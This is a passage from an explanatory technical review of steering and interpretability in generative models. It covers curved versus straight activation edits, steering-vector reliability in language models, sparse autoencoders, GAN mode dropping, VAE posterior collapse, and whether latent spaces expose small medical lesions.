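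To find out why, the researchers wrote prompts for five ordered stages of hair curliness: straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. They generated all five from the same noise and recorded the activations in one block. If curliness had a single direction, the five stages would lie along a line. They measured how far each middle stage was from the line between the first and last stages, on a scale from 0 (on the line) to 1 (displacement entirely perpendicular to it). Every middle stage of every concept they tested scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7, so no choice of α could make a straight edit reach those stages.

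Their remedy, KANSteer, fits a curve through the stages. One learned function e gives the position of an activation x along the curve, and another function γ turns a position back into a point in activation space. The edit is

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

The added vector depends on where x starts. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the edit reduces to x + αw, which is ordinary steering. The functions are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which compute each output coordinate as a flexible function of the single position z. NeuralODE paths in StyleGAN2 curve for the same reason, but they are guided by a classifier, while KANSteer learns from examples of the intermediate stages.

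| Measure, averaged over concepts | Straight edit | Curved edit |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended change (higher is better) | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Share of activation change left unexplained | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The curve was better on every measure, including in two other FLUX.1 settings where the researchers used it without refitting. A curve fitted only to straight, slightly wavy and wavy hair could also produce curly and coily hair, while the straight edit produced visible flaws.

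The curve's advantage over a straight edit depended on the concept. For human age, where the stages lay close to a line, a straight edit still reached the target, and its main flaw was uneven progress. For hair, the straight edit's predicted changes had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.88 for the curve. The curve still left almost half of the activation change unexplained, so a single coordinate doesn't capture everything that changes as hair becomes curlier. Some of the bending might come from the prompts, because "wavy" and "coily" may have different associations.

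### The same calculation in a language model

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A common steering method, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of texts that differ only in whether they show a behaviour, such as agreeing with the user. It averages the differences between the pairs' activations and adds the resulting vector to the activations while the model generates text. Larsen and colleagues also used a difference of means, but computed it from labelled faces instead of paired texts.

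Steering can work on average but fail on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this with Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others, and on some questions it pushed the model the wrong way.

Braun found two warning signs that an editor can check before steering:

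- **Disagreement between pairs.** Steering was less reliable when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in different directions.
- **Overlap between groups.** Steering was less reliable when examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along the steering vector.

More data may not fix the first problem. Suppose each pair's difference has length 1 and the average cosine similarity between two differences is ρ. With many pairs, the mean difference has a length of about √ρ, and each difference typically has a cosine similarity of √ρ with that mean. If ρ is 0.1, that similarity is only about 0.32. Adding more pairs makes the estimate of the mean more precise, but the mean still describes each pair poorly.

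Braun also wrote the training examples in seven different prompt styles. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one style tended to be hard to steer with the others. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from how the model represents the behaviour. Braun concludes that one straight direction is too simple for many behaviours, much as Butt and colleagues found for hair. The study covers one older model and questions with two fixed answers, so the success rates may not apply to open-ended text from current models.

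### One vector for text and images

Some recent models use the same weights to generate text and images as a single sequence of text and image tokens. Zeng, Subramani and their co-authors asked whether a vector computed from text could steer images in such a model, and whether one computed from images could steer text. For emotion, they computed one vector by comparing sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another by comparing images edited to look happier or sadder. They then added each vector to both kinds of token.

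A language model judged whether each steered output showed more of the intended property than the unsteered one. The researchers combined the results over a range of edit strengths into a score for each vector, then divided the transferred vector's score by the score of a vector from the same medium. In UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text.

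The table gives this ratio for five of the eight concepts, averaged over three models and several ranges of layers:

| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A weak text vector can still have a ratio above 1. In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, the vectors computed from images steered images poorly, which makes the text vectors look good by comparison. The ratios also compare each vector over its own range of strengths, and transferred vectors usually needed higher strengths. The failure on left and right serves as an informal control because it shows that the judge didn't award points to every steered output. Random vectors would have been a stricter control.

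In UniAR's middle layers, the direction from sad to happy partly matched between images and text. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, whereas random directions would have a similarity of almost 0. Images and text still occupied separate regions, with the average happy image over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image.

Vectors for purely linguistic properties also changed the images. A vector for formal language gave people more formal clothes. One for French produced ornate buildings and Art Nouveau posters, but also made people look more feminine. The change in people's appearance is another example of entanglement, since nothing about writing in French requires it.

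### More concepts than dimensions

One possible reason for such side effects is that a model represents more concepts than its layers have dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the research on this idea, which is called superposition. In the usual model, an activation is a sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where each w is the direction of one feature and each f is the feature's current value. A space with m dimensions has room for at most m perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, some of the directions must overlap. If the directions have length 1, reading feature i with a dot product gives

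w_i·h = f_i + Σ f_j (w_i·w_j), summed over the other features j

The second term is called interference. For example, three directions can share a plane if they are 120 degrees apart, which makes the dot product of any two −½. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Replacing the negative readings with zero gives the correct answer. This is why superposition can work well when few features are active at once.

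Now suppose that only the second feature is active and an editor adds w₁ to turn on the first. The readings become ½, ½ and −1, so the first feature appears at half strength and the second falls to half strength. If the second feature had been off, the same edit would have turned the first on at full strength. Even a perfectly estimated direction can therefore have side effects that depend on what else is in the picture or text.

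### Sparse autoencoders in an image generator

A sparse autoencoder is designed to undo superposition by finding the separate directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of scores and keeps only the largest few. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score by a learned direction and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts so the sum comes close to the original activation. Like GANSpace and SeFa, the method uses no labels, but it can find many more directions than the layer has dimensions.

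In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four important blocks of SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can generate an image in one step. They used images generated from 1.5 million captions. Each image's activations form a 16 by 16 grid, which gave 384 million examples per block. Their best version had 5,120 directions per block, four times the number of dimensions in the block's activations, and used 160 of them at each grid position.

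Because every position has its own activation, an editor can add a direction in just one part of the image:

Δ′_ij = Δ_ij + A_ij f

Here Δ_ij is the block's output at position (i, j), f is the learned direction and A_ij is the edit strength at that position. Setting A to zero outside a chosen area confines the direct edit to that area, although later layers may spread the effect. An edit along a direction in StyleGAN's W can't be confined this way, because one code affects the whole image.

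One block appeared to mainly affect composition, another to add details and a third to control colour and style. The directions also worked in SDXL Turbo with four steps and in the ordinary SDXL model, which uses many more, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on images generated in one step.

Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They moved some of the sparse autoencoder features from one image to the corresponding region of the other, then checked how well the result matched the new prompt and how much else had changed. Over 296 examples in nine categories, moving these features allowed finer control than moving individual neurons or copying the block's whole output. Copying the whole output is the paper's version of activation steering, but it copies everything from a single image. The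 study therefore doesn't show that sparse autoencoders beat a difference of means, which would average out most of what is specific to one image.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simple averages?

Language models provide the more direct comparison. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods for detecting concepts in text and steering the model towards them, using Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. For detection, methods such as the difference of means did best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

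Part of the problem may have been how features were chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and name sparse autoencoder features, then repeated the steering test. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that sparse autoencoders contain good steering directions, which the original test often missed. But needing labels to find them removes much of the method's advantage over a difference of means, which uses labels to compute a direction in one step.

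For images, the comparison is closer. Zaleska and colleagues compared their probe vectors with DiffLens, which steers the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 using sparse autoencoder features. Measured by distance from an even split, where lower is better, DiffLens did better on gender (0.046 against 0.087) and age (0.049 against 0.133), while the probes did better on race (0.266 against 0.401). The two methods edit different layers, so the differences in score may not come from how the directions were found.

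High scores on other tests are weaker evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the model's real features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the learned directions could barely move from their random starting points, yet the autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A feature can also match a description in words without the network using it, so it needs to be tested by turning it on and off, as Bau and colleagues did with units.

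## Which features do these latent spaces fail to expose?

Someone may search a latent space for a particular feature, such as a small lesion in a medical scan, and find no direction for it. The feature can be lost in several places, and each has its own test:

| Where the feature is lost | Test |
|---|---|
| The generator never draws it | Compare how often it appears in generated and training images, and try to reconstruct real images that contain it |
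| The edit goes beyond the range of the training data | Measure how far the edit can go, and compare this with the variety in the data |
| The code leaves it out | Compare a classifier's accuracy on the original images with its accuracy on codes or reconstructions |
| Random noise controls it | Keep the code fixed and redraw the noise |
| The search missed it | Check whether the same search can find a similar feature that is known to be there |

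### Objects that a generator leaves out

A GAN can produce convincing images yet never produce some kinds of example found in its training data, a failure called mode dropping. GAN training allows this because the generator's loss depends only on the images it produces. For example, a church with nobody in front of it can look real, so leaving out people adds little to the generator's loss on any one image.

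Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for objects that GANs trained on bedrooms and churches leave out. They used a segmentation network to assign every pixel in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images to one of 336 object classes, then compared the average area that each class covered. People, cars and fences covered less of the images generated by a PGGAN trained on churches than of the real ones.

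To summarise the differences in one number, they used the same formula as the Fréchet inception distance, but applied it to object areas:

‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr( Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½ )

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average areas of each class in the generated and training images, Σ_g and Σ_t are the covariance matrices of those areas, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For bedrooms, an older GAN called WGAN-GP scored 428.4, PGGAN scored 85.2 and StyleGAN scored 22.6. Two random samples of real bedrooms scored 5.57, so sampling error alone doesn't explain StyleGAN's score. StyleGAN's images had about the right amount of bed and curtain, but too few doors, wardrobes and people.

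Rarity only partly explains the omissions. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator neglected people. Bau and colleagues suggest that generators partly skip whatever is hard to draw.

### Reconstructing a photograph to see what disappears

Averages can't show what the generator does where a person should be. An obvious test is to invert a photograph of a person and look at the reconstruction. However, a poor reconstruction might only mean that the search for a code failed. Bau and colleagues therefore made the search easier by splitting the generator in two:

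G(z) = G_f(r)

Here r is the output of the early layers and G_f is the rest of the network. Every image that G can produce is also an image that G_f can produce from some r. If no r gives a certain image, then no code z gives it either. Their method, layer inversion, has three steps:

1. Train a network E, one layer at a time, to recover the codes of generated images.
2. Use E to guess the code of a photograph x, and run the early layers on this guess.
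3. Adjust the output of each early layer by a small amount δ_i to minimise ℓ(x, G_f(r)) + Σ‖δ_i‖², where ℓ measures the difference between the images.

In a test on 100 generated images, layer inversion reproduced the images with an accuracy above 99%. Searching directly for z failed on the same images, even though a perfect code is known to exist for each one, so a failed inversion does not by itself prove that the generator cannot produce an image.

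On real photographs, the same method completely omitted large human figures and the parallel lines of fences. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

A poor reconstruction is now much stronger evidence that the generator can't draw the object, but not quite proof. E was trained only on generated images, and the search stays close to E's estimate, so an unusual photograph is harder to reconstruct than the 100 test images. A good reconstruction is weaker evidence that the generator can draw the object, because the early layers might never produce the r it requires. But if no code produces a person, no latent direction can add one at any edit strength.

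### Omissions that have no name

The 336 classes limit this test to objects that somebody listed in advance. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that restriction for diffusion models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of DINOv2, an image-recognition network that learned without labels. This gave them 32,000 concepts. They then generated images from the captions of 10,000 web pictures and scored each concept k:

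δ(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d_k))

where d_k is the concept's average strength in the generated images minus its average strength in the real ones. A score of 0.5 means no difference. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1, which requires its average strength to fall by at least 2.2 units.

All four models tested, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, tended to suppress concepts more than exaggerate them. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Rare concepts had the largest errors. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion models had a correlation of 0.82, but version 1.5's scores had correlations of only 0.41 and 0.46 with those of the other two models. Many omissions therefore depend on the model.

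This test can't detect a concept that DINOv2 represents poorly, and 10,000 pictures contain few examples of anything rare. Web captions also describe many pictures badly, so a model may leave out a bird feeder because the caption didn't clearly mention one. A low score therefore shows that a model doesn't usually draw something when given such captions, but it may still be able to.

Rare features are often the important ones in medicine. *CheXGenBench* (2025) tested 11 recent text-to-image models on chest X-rays and found that even the best were clearly weak on rare diseases.

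### Edits that stop working

A generator may draw an object but only in the positions, sizes and colours that its training data contained. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured these limits using changes that ordinary image software can make. For each change, they looked for the direction n that minimises

E[ ‖G(z + αn) − edit(G(z), α)‖² ]

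To find a zoom direction, for example, the software enlarges the middle of a generated image, and training adjusts the vector n until the generator produces the same enlargement. The method needs no labels and uses one vector for all of BigGAN's categories.

The directions worked only over a limited range. Zooming in on a Persian cat stopped having any effect past a certain point, and zooming out eventually made the picture unrealistic. A daisy could move up and down but not out of the frame, and a pizza wouldn't rotate. A colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red.

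Jahanian and colleagues suspected the training photographs, since almost all fire engines in them are red. For 100 categories, they compared the variety in the photographs (the standard deviation of brightness, position or size) with the distance between the averages that the largest positive and negative edits could reach. The table gives the correlations for straight and curved edits:

| Edit | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
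|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Categories with more variety allowed larger edits. Laptops appear at many sizes in the photographs and could be resized considerably, while robins appear at similar sizes and could not. However, variety accounts for only 8% to 35% of the differences between categories for straight edits, based on the squared correlations. Curved edits showed the same dependence on the data, so straight paths aren't the main reason for the limits.

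A correlation across categories could have other causes, so a retraining experiment is better evidence. Jahanian and colleagues trained a small GAN on handwritten digits, then trained another on digits they had shifted, resized or otherwise transformed. The added variety allowed larger edits before the digits became badly distorted. Training the generator and the direction together helped further. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, none of these versions gave realistic edits, so adding variety to the data isn't always enough.

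Edits can also sometimes go beyond the training range. StyleGAN could turn faces green, although its training photographs contain no green faces. Its late layers control colour largely separately from shape, which may allow combinations that are absent from the data.

### How a VAE can ignore part of its data

A VAE can lose a feature earlier, when the encoder turns the image into a code. A coordinate may carry only noise, which the decoder ignores, as in the β-VAE example. This is called posterior collapse. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues explained it in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) with a VAE simple enough to solve exactly.

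A linear VAE's decoder outputs Wz + μ plus Gaussian noise, where W is a matrix, z is the code, μ is the average of the data, and the noise has a fixed variance s² in every direction. Suppose that s² is 0.1 and that the data varies along three perpendicular directions, with variances of 4, 0.5 and 0.05. The code has three coordinates, enough for all three directions.

If a column of W has length a and points along one of these directions, the model predicts a variance of a² + s² there. For data whose real variance is λ, the average log-likelihood along that direction is, apart from a constant,

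−½ [ log(a² + s²) + λ/(a² + s²) ]

This is highest when the predicted variance equals the real one, so a² = λ − s². For the direction with variance 4, a² is 3.9. For the direction with variance 0.05, a² would have to be −0.05, which is impossible. The likelihood falls as a increases from zero, so the best length is zero. Lucas and colleagues prove that the VAE's own objective has the same optimum:

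| Variance in the data | Length of decoder column | Encoder's noise variance | Average KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.025 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model keeps the first two directions and drops the third, because the decoder's noise already accounts for more variation along the third direction than the data has.

This calculation does not depend on what the direction means. Suppose the third direction has a value of +0.22 in every patient with a lesion and −0.22 in every patient without one, with equal numbers of each. Its variance is 0.05, and measuring it in the original scan would give a perfect diagnosis. The optimum does not change, because this model's objective depends only on the averages and covariances of the data. If the lesion is unrelated to the other two directions, patients with and without it have the same average code,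 so the difference of class means is zero. Changing the third coordinate does not change the output either.

Real lesions are likely to have low variance because they are small and rare. A lesion of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.04% of a 1024 by 1024 scan. If it changes each of those pixels by half the full brightness range, the total squared change is 400 × 0.25 = 100. Brightening the whole scan by 1% of that range gives 1,048,576 × 0.0001, or about 105. If only one patient in 100 has the lesion, its variance across patients is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1.

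### Choosing the noise level

Whether the model drops a direction depends on s². With s² = 0.02, the example would keep all three directions. With s² = 1, which Lucas and colleagues found in many public VAE programs, it would keep only the first. Multiplying the KL term by β, as β-VAE does, drops the same directions as multiplying s² by β. With β = 6, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the model also drops the direction with variance 0.5. This effect may help explain why β-VAE's coordinates had so little effect on tables of data.

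In the linear model, the fixed noise level causes posterior collapse, though researchers often blame the KL term alone. Lucas and colleagues show that the same bad solutions exist when training maximises the exact likelihood, which contains no KL term. Later work extends this view to non-linear models. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes a critical noise level above which the whole code collapses. *λ-VAE* (2026) attributes collapse to noise that exceeds a coordinate's signal strength and proposes matching the noise to each coordinate's signal.

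To measure collapse in deep VAEs, Lucas and colleagues count a coordinate as collapsed if its KL penalty is below 0.01 for at least 99% of images. They trained VAEs with 200 coordinates on handwritten digits and with 500 on CelebA faces. They either fixed the decoder's noise variance or let training adjust it from a starting value. The table gives the share of coordinates that collapsed:

| Fixed or starting noise variance | Digits, fixed | Digits, adjusted | Faces, fixed | Faces, adjusted |
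|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | 3% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | 0% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

High noise generally caused more collapse, as in the linear model, though the results for faces were irregular. Letting training adjust the noise didn't solve the problem, because its starting value still mattered.

A coordinate can collapse without any loss of information. On both data sets, the models with the best value of the training objective had about half of their coordinates collapsed, which suggests that many coordinates were surplus. Finding out whether a lesion is missing from the code therefore requires testing for that lesion directly rather than counting collapsed coordinates.

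### Do VAEs lose small lesions in practice?

Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *MedVAE*, trained classifiers on the codes of medical images and compared them with classifiers trained on the original images. They tested a VAE made for ordinary photographs and their own version, which they trained on about a million medical images. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. All three ways of shrinking the image reduce its area by a factor of 16:

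| Task | Original | Simple resizing | General VAE | Medical VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignancy in mammograms | 0.661 | 0.655 | 0.597 | 0.661 |
| Calcium deposits in mammograms | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.591 | 0.617 |
| Wrist fractures in X-rays | 0.737 | 0.711 | 0.645 | 0.706 |

The general VAE's codes gave worse results than the original images on all three tasks, while the medical VAE's codes came close to the originals. Results worsened with stronger compression. When the area shrank by a factor of 64, the AUC for wrist fractures fell to 0.588 with the general VAE and 0.667 with the medical one.

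The general VAE could still reconstruct the region around a fracture with lower pixel error than simple resizing could. A low pixel error therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier can use the code, but some of the information may be there in a form that is hard to use. To check whether information is missing or just hard to use, an auditor can also test the decoded images. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) did this for the VAE in Stable Diffusion. A classifier's AUC for lung lesions fell from 0.766 on original chest X-rays to 0.728 on the reconstructions. Most diagnostic features survived, but the small printed annotations became unreadable in almost every image.

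Other results are more favourable. Three radiologists compared 50 chest X-rays showing fractures with the reconstructions from Varma and colleagues' medical VAE, and judged that the VAE preserved the diagnostic features much better than resizing did. *UniMedVL* (2025) shows selected examples in which the VAE of FLUX, a newer image generator, keeps small polyps and the patterns on skin lesions. But *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) reports that the usual eightfold reduction in height and width discards very fine blood vessels.

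Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, tested a fixed classifier on breast lesions before and after reconstruction by a VAE trained partly as a GAN. The AUC for telling malignant lesions from benign ones changed by at most 0.005. This shows that the whole system preserves the diagnosis, but not that the latent code does, because a skip connection carries detail past the code and the decoder also receives the lesion's class as an input. The classifier still changed its answer for 10% to 16% of the lesions, mostly borderline cases.

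These VAEs also have much larger codes than those usually used for editing. Shrinking the area of a 1024 by 1024 scan by a factor of 16 gives a 256 by 256 grid with three numbers at each position, or 196,608 numbers. There is less evidence about compact codes. *Assessing glaucoma in retinal fundus photographs using Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoders* (2021) used 128 numbers and found that reconstructions kept the visible signs of glaucoma but got many blood vessels wrong. Increasing the code to 2,048 numbers made reconstructions more accurate. In *Reconstructing and analyzing the invariances of low‐dose CT image denoising networks*, an ordinary VAE removed some anatomical structures from CT scans and invented others.

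VAEs can therefore lose medically important details, but how much they lose depends on the compression and the training data. None of these experiments separates posterior collapse from other causes, such as a code that is too small. Some VAEs reconstruct lesions badly by design. The review *Variational Autoencoders for Medical Image Segmentation* explains that researchers train them only on healthy brain scans, so that badly reconstructed areas reveal the lesions.

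### Details left to random noise

StyleGAN's layer noise is another source of variation that the latent code w doesn't control, so editing w doesn't change the noise. Karras and colleagues found that the noise determines where individual hairs, freckles and pores appear, but doesn't affect identity or composition. Noise in the early layers has larger effects, such as big curls in the hair and larger shapes in the background.

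A direction in W might make freckles more prominent, but the noise determines where each one goes. Their placement hardly matters in a portrait, but the position of a single dark spot could matter a great deal in generated images of skin.

To test whether noise controls a feature, an auditor can draw many codes and generate several images from each with fresh noise. If s is a measurement such as the number of freckles, its variance splits into two parts:

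Var(s) = Var( E[s | w] ) + E[ Var(s | w) ]

The first term is the variation between codes, and the second is the variation between images with the same code. If the second term is 8 out of a total of 10, the code accounts for only 20% of the variation, and no direction in W can control the rest.

Noise can also control more than texture if a program sets it deliberately. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) reports that replacing random noise with maps computed from the photograph reduced the reconstruction error more than a hundredfold. *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) found that noise maps could control the content of an image and the colours of individual pixels. A nearly perfect inversion may therefore store an important feature in the noise, unless it includes a penalty like the one in StyleGAN2's method.

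### Directions that a search overlooks

Even if the latent code controls a feature, a search may miss it. GANSpace and SeFa rank directions that make large changes first, so the direction for a small lesion can fall far down the list, and a person stops reading after the first few dozen entries. SeFa missed even eyeglasses, which InterFaceGAN found using labels.

*Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) applied an unsupervised search for latent directions to a GAN and a VAE trained on chest CT scans. The directions showed that both models had captured three-dimensional structure, although they were trained only on flat slices. That structure affects most of each image, so finding it gives little information about whether a nodule a few millimetres wide also has a direction.

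Labels help expose only features that someone has recognised and labelled. A radiologist can label known kinds of lesion, but not a sign of disease that no one has recognised yet. An unsupervised search may also miss the sign if it ranks too low. Training the generator with a classifier, as in StylEx, can help expose such a sign if the classifier uses it.

Some features don't steadily increase or decrease along any one direction. Suppose a coordinate x has a standard Gaussian distribution and a feature appears whenever x is above 1 or below −1. The code determines the feature completely, but the average x is zero both with and without it, so the difference of class means is zero. Increasing x from −2 to 2 removes the feature and then brings it back. A classifier that also receives x² would detect the feature perfectly. Superposition can also hide a feature by making its direction overlap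 with others.

### Why a failed search does not show absence

One working direction is enough to show that the generator can produce a change. A failed search rules out only the directions it could have found, so its value as evidence depends on how often the same method finds features that do exist.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a generator's code controls a certain lesion. If the search finds 90% of the features the code controls, failing to find the lesion lowers this chance to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the search finds only 20% of them, the chance falls only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

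The detection rate for small features is usually unknown, but an auditor can estimate it by planting some. The auditor adds artificial spots of various sizes and brightnesses to some of the training images, trains the generator, and checks that the spots appear in its output and that the latent code controls them. Then someone who doesn't know about the spots runs the search. If the search misses spots as small and faint as the lesion, its failure to find the lesion is only weak evidence that the latent space doesn't expose it. Bau and colleagues used the same kind of check when they tested layer inversion on images that the generator was known to be able to produce. But planted spots are simpler than real lesions, so a search that finds them could still miss a lesion with an irregular shape or a faint edge.
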